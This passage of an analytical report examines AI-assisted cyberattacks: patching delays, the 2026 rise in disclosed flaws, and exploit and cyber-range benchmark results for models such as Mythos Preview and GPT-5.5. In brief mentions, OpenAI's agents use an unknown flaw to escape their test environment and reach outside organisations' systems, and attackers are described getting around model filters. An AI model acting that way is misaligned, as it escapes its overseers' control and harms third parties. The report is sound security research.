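The figures don't measure AI's share of these attacks. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) links the 31% to AI-assisted attacks, but Verizon's figure counts every exploited flaw, whether or not attackers used AI. The data also end before the 2026 surge in AI vulnerability research. Help Net Security attributes the rise mainly to slow patching.

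### How long owners take to patch

Verizon measures patching by looking at the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which owners have the most reason to fix. In 2025, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before. They had fixed another 58% on some of their machines and had not fixed the remaining 16% on any.

The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had not finished fixing most of these flaws, so the median can only cover those they fully fixed, and it understates how long systems stay exposed. The count also starts when a scanner detects the flaw, which may be well after the flaw became public.

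Organisations patched more in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of flaws grew faster. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to deal with, up from 11. Counting each flaw on each machine separately, defenders made 63.7 million fixes before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. The share of these early fixes in the total still fell from 17% to 12%.

Insecure settings last longer than missing updates. In cloud systems run by outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months, while half of the gaps in multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) were gone within about a month. Verizon says this is because everyone agrees multifactor authentication should be on, while deciding which permissions are excessive takes judgement and time.

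According to Verizon, in 2025 attackers had used 29% of the flaws in the catalogue before public disclosure. Owners of vulnerable systems had at least some warning of the other 71%. The catalogue covers only flaws that attackers are known to use, so these shares don't apply to vulnerabilities in general.

US policy is now based on the expectation that defenders will have little warning before an attack. In a directive of 10 June, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. The criteria include evidence of exploitation, an attack that can be automated and a machine that is exposed to the internet. Agencies had 180 days to start meeting these deadlines.

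Most organisations have always taken far longer than three days to fix flaws. In each of the four years Verizon studied, between 60% and 70% of the catalogue's flaws were still open a week after detection. Dewhurst calls the three-day deadline ambitious because working out which machines are affected and who owns them can take a long time. He suggests blocking the known attack at a firewall in the meantime, though he considers this an imperfect stopgap.

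### An example: 100,000 exposed machines

Suppose a supplier publishes a flaw and its fix on the same day, when 100,000 machines on the internet have the flaw. Owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. The number still exposed after *t* days is:

**exposed machines = 100,000 × 0.5^(t/30)**

About 89,000 vulnerable machines are still exposed on day 5, and 25,000 on day 60. An agent that shortens exploit development from 60 days to 5 therefore gives the attacker more than three times as many possible targets, even though the number of vulnerable machines at the start is the same.

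Faster patching helps much less against the early exploit. If owners patched half of the remaining machines every 15 days, only 6,250 machines would still be vulnerable when the later exploit was ready on day 60, a quarter as many as before, but about 79,000 would still be vulnerable to the one ready on day 5. If an attacker has the exploit before the fix exists, all 100,000 machines are exposed, no matter how diligent their owners are.

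Real patching has a different shape. The table compares the example with what Verizon found for flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

| Time | Still open in the example | Still open in Verizon's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 85% | 60–70% |
| 28 days | 52% | 35% |
| Long run | close to 0% | about 9% |

The organisations in Verizon's data started patching faster than the owners in the example, then slowed down and never finished. This has little effect on the number of exposed machines in the first weeks, but a large effect later. The formula predicts that about 22 of 100,000 machines are still exposed after a year. If owners never patch 9,000 of the machines and patch the rest at the same rate as before, about 9,020 are still exposed, so an attacker who arrives then finds roughly 400 times as many as the formula predicts.

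Some of these machines have no update available, some belong to owners who don't know they exist, and some owners have decided that an interruption would be worse than the risk. CISA's additions on 26 August 2026 show that machines can stay unpatched for years. Five of the six flaws dated from 2015 to 2022, and one, in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, had had a fix for seven years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*.

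The example also treats a patched machine as safe. If an attacker gets in on day 5 and the owner installs the fix on day 10, the attacker may still be inside on day 11. In the Ivanti case, the security company Rapid7 advised customers to look for signs of a break-in after patching and to replace any credentials that might have leaked. The number of machines still unpatched on a given day can therefore be much smaller than the number that attackers control.

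### The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026

The number of known flaws jumped while owners were falling behind. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to grow further because public records lag behind discovery.

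The spike coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model caused it. The organisations had access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Some of them also described a real improvement. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attempts by hired experts to break in) in less than three weeks.

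But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A company that spends far more on searching its code will probably find more flaws, even with last year's model. Epoch AI points to AISLE, a start-up that claims some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large body of code.

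The other evidence for this reading comes from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Those tools, several of which used AI, had already searched the code, so they may have left little to find. The result supports the view that older models were already good at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that they would have matched Mythos Preview on code that nobody had searched with AI.

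Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This would matter in practice because people have to check what a model reports. When AISI had models review its source code, this method produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise. It was the easiest method to set up but became the most labour-intensive, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to spend so much time sorting through the reports.

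Both readings can be true, since companies have more reason to pay for a search when the model is good at it. To separate them, researchers would have to give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same unsearched code. The count of 21 organisations can't separate them. It also covers organisations chosen because they used Mythos Preview, so it does not show that disclosures rose 262% across the software industry.

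### Discovery helps only once owners install the fix

A flaw that defenders find was already on every machine that ran the software, and an attacker could have found it first. But once the supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what changed. Dewhurst says they now use AI to do this in record time. Any competent attacker can then study a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about before, while nearly all the affected machines still have it. The risk may therefore rise on the day of publication, and it falls below its original level only after enough owners have installed the fix.

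This temporary rise doesn't happen when the people who find a flaw also run the only affected system, because they can repair it before telling anyone, as AISI did with its cloud platform. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a larger case. Teams from nine UK government organisations spent £13,000 on computing in a month and identified 407 weaknesses in their public code, at about £32 each, not counting the staff who checked them. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The centre still warns that finding weaknesses doesn't fix them, because each one has to pass through the same queue of review and repair as any other.

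For software that runs on other people's machines, a simple relation shows what the rise in disclosures can do:

**open flaws at any time = new flaws per month × months each stays open**

A hypothetical company that learns of 10 serious flaws a month and takes 45 days to fix each one has about 15 open at any time. If disclosures rise by 262%, it learns of about 36 a month and has about 54 open if it still takes 45 days to fix each one. To get back to 15, it would have to fix each flaw in about 12 days. All the starting figures except the 262% are invented, and the example somewhat overstates the problem because one update often fixes many flaws.

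The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem: reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates. It says the resulting backlog has forced some programmes that accept reports from outside researchers to close, including curl's. If more of them close, defenders could benefit less from easier discovery, because they would have fewer ways to report flaws to someone who can fix them.

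In the long run, defenders should still benefit from finding flaws before attackers do, provided that the fixes are installed. If they don't look, attackers with similar tools can find the flaws instead. But defenders gain little on machines that nobody ever patches, and for those machines publishing a flaw only tells attackers what to try.

### Do attackers need new flaws?

Sabin (2026) argued in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences by using familiar methods faster. Her Axios article came after OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. She described agents using stolen passwords and exposed API keys (codes that give one program access to another). Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security company Corridor who helped investigate some of the incidents, called the hacks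 "quite limited, quite rudimentary". He said defenders had known about such weaknesses for decades and knew how to prevent them.

In many of the newly reported cases, the agents were only reading public databases and websites, so the number of incidents overstates the number of break-ins. The cases also can't show which methods an agent would use against defences it had to get past, because an agent that can choose its targets will tend to succeed where defences are weakest. But OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in July, when they needed one to get out of their test environment.

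Verizon's data on ordinary attackers fit Sabin's argument better. Verizon had evidence of attacks in the previous 12 months for 991 of the catalogue's flaws. Attackers used nearly half of those almost every day, and 80% of the flaws used that often dated from before 2024, so owners of the affected systems had had about two years to install a fix.

Attackers eventually lose interest in most old flaws. Verizon estimates that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw falls by about half within 30 days of the last attack, and after a year is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Verizon says this is because attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits at once, and warns that AI could change this. An agent that can try hundreds of old flaws with little effort would put neglected machines at risk again without finding any new flaws.

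How much exposed vulnerable systems help an attacker depends on the target. A criminal who will take money from anyone can choose among unmaintained machines. A spy who wants one well-run company's files may find every old flaw patched, and then has to deceive an employee, find a bad setting or exploit a new flaw before the company patches it.

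## Turning a flaw into access: what exploit tests measure

An attacker needs a working exploit to use a new flaw before the system's owner patches it, and often nobody has published one yet. How hard it is to build one depends on the flaw. If a web server gives its data to anyone who requests it, finding the flaw is almost the same as exploiting it. This was true of some servers in Anthropic's incidents, which required no login.

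Most exploit tests use flaws that take much more work. For example, a program may write more data into memory than it has made room for. Sending it too much data will usually just crash it. To take control, an attacker has to work out exactly what to overwrite so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. Operating systems and browsers make this harder with standard protections, such as changing where things sit in memory each time a program starts or confining risky code to a sandbox.

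### Why a crash is weaker evidence than control

A crash shows that a flaw is real and that an attacker can trigger it. It may also take a service offline for a while. But it doesn't show that anyone can use the flaw to read files or gain a foothold, and some flaws never allow more than a crash.

*CyberGym* (2025) introduced a test that an agent can pass just by crashing a program. The agent gets a written description of one of 1,507 historical flaws and the source code of the affected software, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has since reached 74%, according to Epoch AI, which suspects that the test is now too easy to distinguish between the best models.

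*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a crash into a working exploit. It includes 520 flaws in ordinary programs, mostly from CyberGym. The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Even with standard protections off, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 12 of the 520, or about 2%. Part of the gap between 74% and 2% must come from flaws that nobody could exploit, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws are probably exploitable with protections off.

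An agent that fails to take control of its target may still have completed most of the steps needed to do so. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far agents got on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. It divided exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and checked each one automatically. All the engine's standard protections were on. The agent got a description of the flaw, the source code and the fix, which is roughly what an attacker has once a fix is public. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and received credit for any capability it achieved in at least one attempt.

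| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control of memory inside the engine's sandbox | Some access to memory beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If triggering a flaw counted as success, GPT-5.5 would score about three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview went on to run its own code on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 did this on none with the researchers' own software and on one with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

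Running code inside V8 still doesn't give an attacker control of the whole computer. The browser keeps the engine inside another sandbox, so the attacker would need a second exploit to escape it.

These exploits cost much less than they can be worth. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it used to run code. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

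### What the agent starts with

Some benchmarks come much closer than others to the conditions an attacker would face. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 web applications with published flaws, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files. *ExploitGym* covers 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

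| Test | What the agent starts with | Standard protections | Success | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CyberGym* | Description and source code | Not part of the test | A crash | Opus 4.6: 74% |
| *CVE-Bench*, OpenAI's version with 34 applications | A running application, without a description or source code | Not part of the test | One of eight harmful outcomes | GPT-5.3-Codex: 90% |
| *ExploitBench* | Description, source code and the fix | On | Running code, best of three attempts | Mythos Preview: 18 of 41; GPT-5.5: 0 |
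| *ExploitGym*, scored setting | Description, source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Off | Running code through the given flaw | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898; GPT-5.5: 120 |
| *ExploitGym*, repeat of the successes | The same | On | The same | Mythos Preview: 45; GPT-5.5: 21 |

The 90% figure comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists it alongside the original results from March 2025, when the best agents succeeded on 10% of applications without a description and 12.5% with one. However, OpenAI used the benchmark's first version, and reviewers later found flaws in how that version judged success.

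CVE-Bench calls the setting in which the agent gets no description of the flaw "zero-day", which is misleading because all the flaws are published. An agent with internet access might identify the application and look up its known flaws, which is much easier than discovering one. OpenAI has published CVE-Bench scores for models that could browse, and Epoch AI uses only those. Since real attackers can browse too, these scores are useful evidence of how well models can attack unpatched web applications, but they are weak evidence of how well models can find unknown flaws.

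Protections make the biggest visible difference in ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues switched them back on and repeated only the attacks that had worked. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 (29%) and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 (18%). Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and all the models from outside OpenAI and Anthropic had no successes left. In one case, GPT-5.4 had turned a bug that crashed only a developers' version of V8 into an exploit for the ordinary version. That exploit no longer worked with the protections on. Standard protections therefore stop most of these exploits, but a system's owner can't count on them against the strongest models.

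ExploitGym and ExploitBench report very different success rates even for the same model attacking the same target, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8. With protections on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 9% of ExploitGym's V8 flaws (17 of 185) and 44% of ExploitBench's. ExploitBench's flaws were known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, while many of ExploitGym's may not allow it. ExploitBench also gave the model the fix for each flaw and three attempts. Neither percentage is the chance that Mythos Preview can exploit the next flaw found in Chrome.

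Any working flaw is enough for an attacker, but ExploitGym's main score counts only exploits of the flaw the agent was given. Agents often broke in through a different one. With those cases included, Mythos Preview succeeded on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, which removes most of the gap between their main scores. In many of these cases the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby, which is a form of discovery. In others it may have used an old flaw it had memorized, since the software versions were out of date.

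The ExploitGym scores also come from models without cyber classifiers. With OpenAI's usual filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. An attacker would have to get around the filters, obtain approved access or use a model without filters.

### Later models, including ones anyone can download

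The ExploitGym and ExploitBench papers date from May 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, released in June, the model is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit development, but far better than Claude Opus 4.8.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, have also improved. *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), includes a comparison by Anthropic on flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. With that many attempts, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. If the comparison is sound, keeping Mythos Preview from the public delayed wide access to this skill by about four months, but this is only one comparison. Across twelve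 security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match the scores of closed ones about eight months later.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that low scores may partly reflect tests that end too soon. They ran MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, on ExploitBench with protections on. In 93% of runs it stopped before using up its 2,000 turns, usually with a message that it had finished or could get no further. On the 21 flaws for which they count Mythos Preview as having run code, MiMo achieved 32% of the possible capabilities when runs ended at the point where it first stopped. Making it continue raised this to 53%, and further changes to how they ran it raised it to 67%.

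GPT-5.5 had scored 59% on the same flaws, but with only 300 turns, so the comparison doesn't show that MiMo is the better model. The percentages also give credit for partial progress, so MiMo's score doesn't mean it fully exploited two-thirds of the flaws. Still, an attacker who keeps a model running may get considerably more out of it than a standard test suggests. The extra turns helped less as the runs went on, so adding more turns probably can't make up for every gap in skill.

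### A 69% success rate on 300 prepared servers

In June 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues reported a test that looks more like an ordinary attack on a server (*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). They gave 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, only a server's network address and told them to gain control of its command line. The best result was 69.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the worst was 10.7%.

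Luo and colleagues put one vulnerable program on every server and chose only flaws that allow an attacker to take control, so the 69% success rate does not apply to real servers in general. On the internet, most of the servers an agent tries may have no such flaw. If 5% had one, a figure invented for illustration, the same agent would get into about 3.5% of the servers it tried.

The test was also narrower than the number 300 suggests, because it covered only 30 flaws, published between 2015 and 2025, with ten servers for each. The ten differed only in the secure programs running beside the vulnerable one. The best model succeeded on 69.3% of servers with one secure program and 68.7% of those with three. This suggests that picking out the vulnerable program among a few others isn't much of an obstacle, but the test didn't measure how models would do on the thousands of flaws it left out.

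Each model also had three attempts at each server and needed only one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 69.3% success rate over three attempts would mean about 33% for a single attempt. The real single-attempt rate is probably higher, because a model that succeeds once on an easy server will often succeed again. The three-attempt rate matters more to an attacker who can keep trying, and the single-attempt rate to one who expects the first failure to set off an alarm. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) notes that most studies measure whether a model can succeed at all and ignore how consistently it does so. To measure consistency, the study ran each model 100 times against an unchanged target.

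The agents in Luo and colleagues' test didn't have to write exploits either, because they had a widely used toolkit of ready-made ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited one flaw published after its training data ended, because the toolkit already contained an exploit for it. Luo and colleagues count this as success against a flaw the model had never seen. That's true, but a person had already done the hardest part, writing the exploit. The agent had to identify the software, choose the right exploit and set it up correctly.

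So the test is a poor measure of exploit building, but quite a good one of whether agents can use old exploits on neglected machines, as many real attackers do. It measured only the first step of such an attack. Luo and colleagues point out that a damaging attack would usually have to continue into other machines, and that real networks may have active defences and decoys, which their test servers lacked.

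### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

The many tests use different conditions, which makes it hard to tell how quickly the underlying skill is growing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 scored about as high as the trend predicted for a model seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

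Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploit building in some form, so the index supports claims about exploits much better than claims about discovery. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's cyber ranges. It also did unusually well on an Anthropic benchmark of 405 smart contracts (programs on the Ethereum blockchain) that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the model gets the code and up to eight attempts to find and exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract, but the robberies were public knowledge, so the model may have learned about some of them in training.

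The index also helps explain why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers had run some benchmarks on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other benchmarks were too easy to show a gap between the models. Still, the two intervals overlap, and "seven months" assumes that progress would otherwise have followed a straight line. The index doesn't measure how many more systems an attacker could break into.

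The main evidence against a leap is the single minor flaw Mythos Preview found in curl and AISLE's claim about small open models. Both concern finding flaws rather than exploiting them. A model could be excellent at building exploits and still find little to exploit in code as heavily searched as curl's. AISLE's claim is even less relevant to exploit building, because a model can recognise a flaw without knowing how to use it.

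Other evidence suggests that AI was already good at discovery. Lbath and colleagues report that by June 2025, companies that pay for reports of flaws had judged 72% of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW genuine. Two months later, another system confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported in Android apps. Independent firms later confirmed 91% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. These percentages measure how often a report is right, and nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. They also come from different software, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

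In 2025, curl's maintainer found most AI reports invalid, and only about 5% of all reports curl received that year were confirmed. In 2026 he described many high-quality AI reports, though mostly of low- and medium-severity flaws. This fits the idea that many AI tools, including Mythos Preview, got better at finding flaws.

Finding flaws and building exploits aren't completely separate skills. An agent that suspects a flaw can try to exploit it, and if the exploit works, the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. Better exploit building can therefore make discovery more useful even if the agent finds no more flaws. The curl and AISLE evidence is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, but it has little bearing on whether the model was a big advance in exploiting them.

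### Have attacks started sooner?

In public records up to mid-July 2026, Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attacks now start sooner after a flaw becomes public. Such a change might be expected if AI had made exploits much easier for attackers to build, and in demonstrations models have written exploits from public fixes within hours. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code didn't appear sooner either. It appeared a median of five days after publication in 2026, compared with one or two days in the years from 2020 to 2025.

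Some kinds of change wouldn't show up in these records. Attackers who build their own exploits have no reason to publish them, and CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack. The median delay was already so short that it could hardly fall further, and it wouldn't change if AI let attackers exploit many more flaws, each within the usual few days. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet be using these systems on a large scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't capture, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

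## Multi-step attacks in simulated networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine, but the target is often on another. To reach it, the attacker has to explore the network, find passwords or further flaws, move from machine to machine and turn back when a route leads nowhere. A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an agent can do all this in one continuous attack.

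### How a cyber range works

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained why the institute was moving from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges. The tasks mostly ran on a few Linux servers that could all contact each other, so an agent could quickly map the whole network. They also contained few false trails. Real company networks have firewalls between their parts, run Windows as well as Linux, and hold useful information in scattered places. For example, a document on one machine might describe systems in another part of the network. AISI builds its ranges from full virtual machines to reproduce these features. Ghanem suspects that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

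The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. Its builders arranged the weaknesses in a chain of 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI records how far each attempt gets and whether it completes the chain. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, models an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

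AISI tested Mythos Preview with network access, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both ranges have these conditions, and their builders made sure that a route to the goal exists. This amounts to setting the reachable share and the weak share to 1 in the formula for expected loss.

### From the first completion to a common result

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with such equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

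The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
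| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| April | Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes would still have appeared about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. AISI points out that a developer can therefore improve performance without releasing a new model.

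### Average steps and full completion

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps completed came from the three attempts that finished. Its ten attempts averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 220 steps in total, and the three complete ones account for 96 of those. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6 averaged over all its attempts.

Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it completed the range and Opus 4.6 did not. Similar averages can hide the difference that matters to an attacker who needs control of the entire network, such as a criminal who wants to lock every machine and demand a ransom.

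Other attackers need much less. A thief who wants one database may get it long before the last step, so the full-completion rate would understate the danger to the company that holds it. The steps also differ in difficulty and in what they give the attacker. Researchers could report how often the agent reached each valuable target on the network, and AISI partly does this by marking milestones along the chain.

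It is also hard to tell why an agent stops. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. The difference would matter if a person were helping, because someone who knew the missing technique could supply it once, but an agent that keeps losing track of its plan would need constant supervision.

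### How much text the agent may process

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and evaluators cap the number an agent may use in one attempt. An agent that reaches the cap fails, even if it was about to succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI had tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped every attempt at 10 million, it would have reported that none of them could complete the range. Its usual cap for the range is 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that cap in April.

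On tasks that test a single skill, AISI and Irregular measured how the success rate grows with the budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

**success rate ≈ starting rate + gain per doubling × number of doublings**

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the token budget adds five percentage points to the success rate. Going from 10 million to 80 million tokens takes three doublings, so it adds 15 points. Adding another 15 would take a total budget of 640 million. This pattern must eventually stop, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, and it may not hold for ranges. Completing a range takes a long sequence of actions, so the success rate can stay at zero until the budget is large enough for the whole sequence and then rise quickly.

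Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so tests with small budgets understate how fast models are improving. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, this length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's widely quoted estimate that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget. Over the past year's models, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

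Tokens cost little compared with what an attack could earn. At advertised prices, an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. But a low price only helps an attacker if some attempts succeed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks.

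Irregular has proposed a measure that takes failures into account:

**cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes**

With a very small token budget, no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is infinite. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about money would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to use a larger one.

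An attacker with 100 million tokens can also make ten short attempts instead of one long one, but repetition helps only if each attempt is long enough to succeed. On The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, because no model AISI tested had finished it with that few tokens.

### AgentCyberRange and its decoys

A single range can show how an agent performs on one network, but the agent may do much better or worse on another. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of test environments at Fudan University in Shanghai and published it for others to use. One part tests breaking into a network, and the other tests moving around inside it.

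In the first part, the agent gets the address of a web application and has to find and exploit its flaws. The 15 real applications contain 110 flaws, of which 18 are zero-days, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. In the second part, the agent gets the address of one entry machine and has to take over as much of the network behind it as it can. The eight networks have 156 machines in all. Of these, 43 lie on the intended routes, and the other 113 are decoys with nothing useful to exploit. The scoring program places markers on the machines and checks which machines the agent reached. Some networks also have defensive software or a simulated defender.

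Of the six agents tested, GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best, solving an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks over three attempts. When the researchers gave it detailed hints, including the type of each web flaw and the specific weaknesses in the networks, its scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Finding the flaws was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed more than half the tasks with the hints.

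Agents wasted much of their effort on the decoys. Experienced human testers guess which machines are worth attacking from what each one does, and the agents were often bad at this. They also failed to use the access they had gained. One network required the agent to take over an internal wiki, search it for passwords, use them to read the source code of another application, and find a new flaw in that code. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never found the remaining steps. In the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and only 11% of those six away.

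Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents are not yet reliable at carrying out a complete attack. The evidence supports this for the agents as tested, but the test had a two-hour limit and allowed at most 500 actions on each network. GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average, so some of its attempts may well have run out of time. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, and the researchers left those trials out of its score. A patient attacker using a model without safeguards would not be held back by the time limit or by refusals.

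GPT-5.5's 31.7% in AgentCyberRange isn't comparable to its similar result on The Last Ones, where it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The 31.7% is the share of tasks it completed, which could mean that it took over a few networks entirely or made a little progress in all of them. The best agents took over nearly everything in some AgentCyberRange networks and got no further than the entry machine in others.

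Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* focuses more on agents' decisions. Irregular studies real incidents and draws each one as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree. The benchmark tests agents on single skills, on one branch of a tree and on complete attacks with several possible routes. It records errors such as choosing a branch that can't work or acting on mistaken beliefs about the network. Some scenarios include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password.

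Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have learned the solutions in training. Outsiders therefore can't check how realistic or difficult the scenarios are. Irregular's description of the benchmark also includes no scores. Anyone can inspect AgentCyberRange, but its solutions may end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores less meaningful.

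### When the first attempt fails

An attacker can run an agent more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

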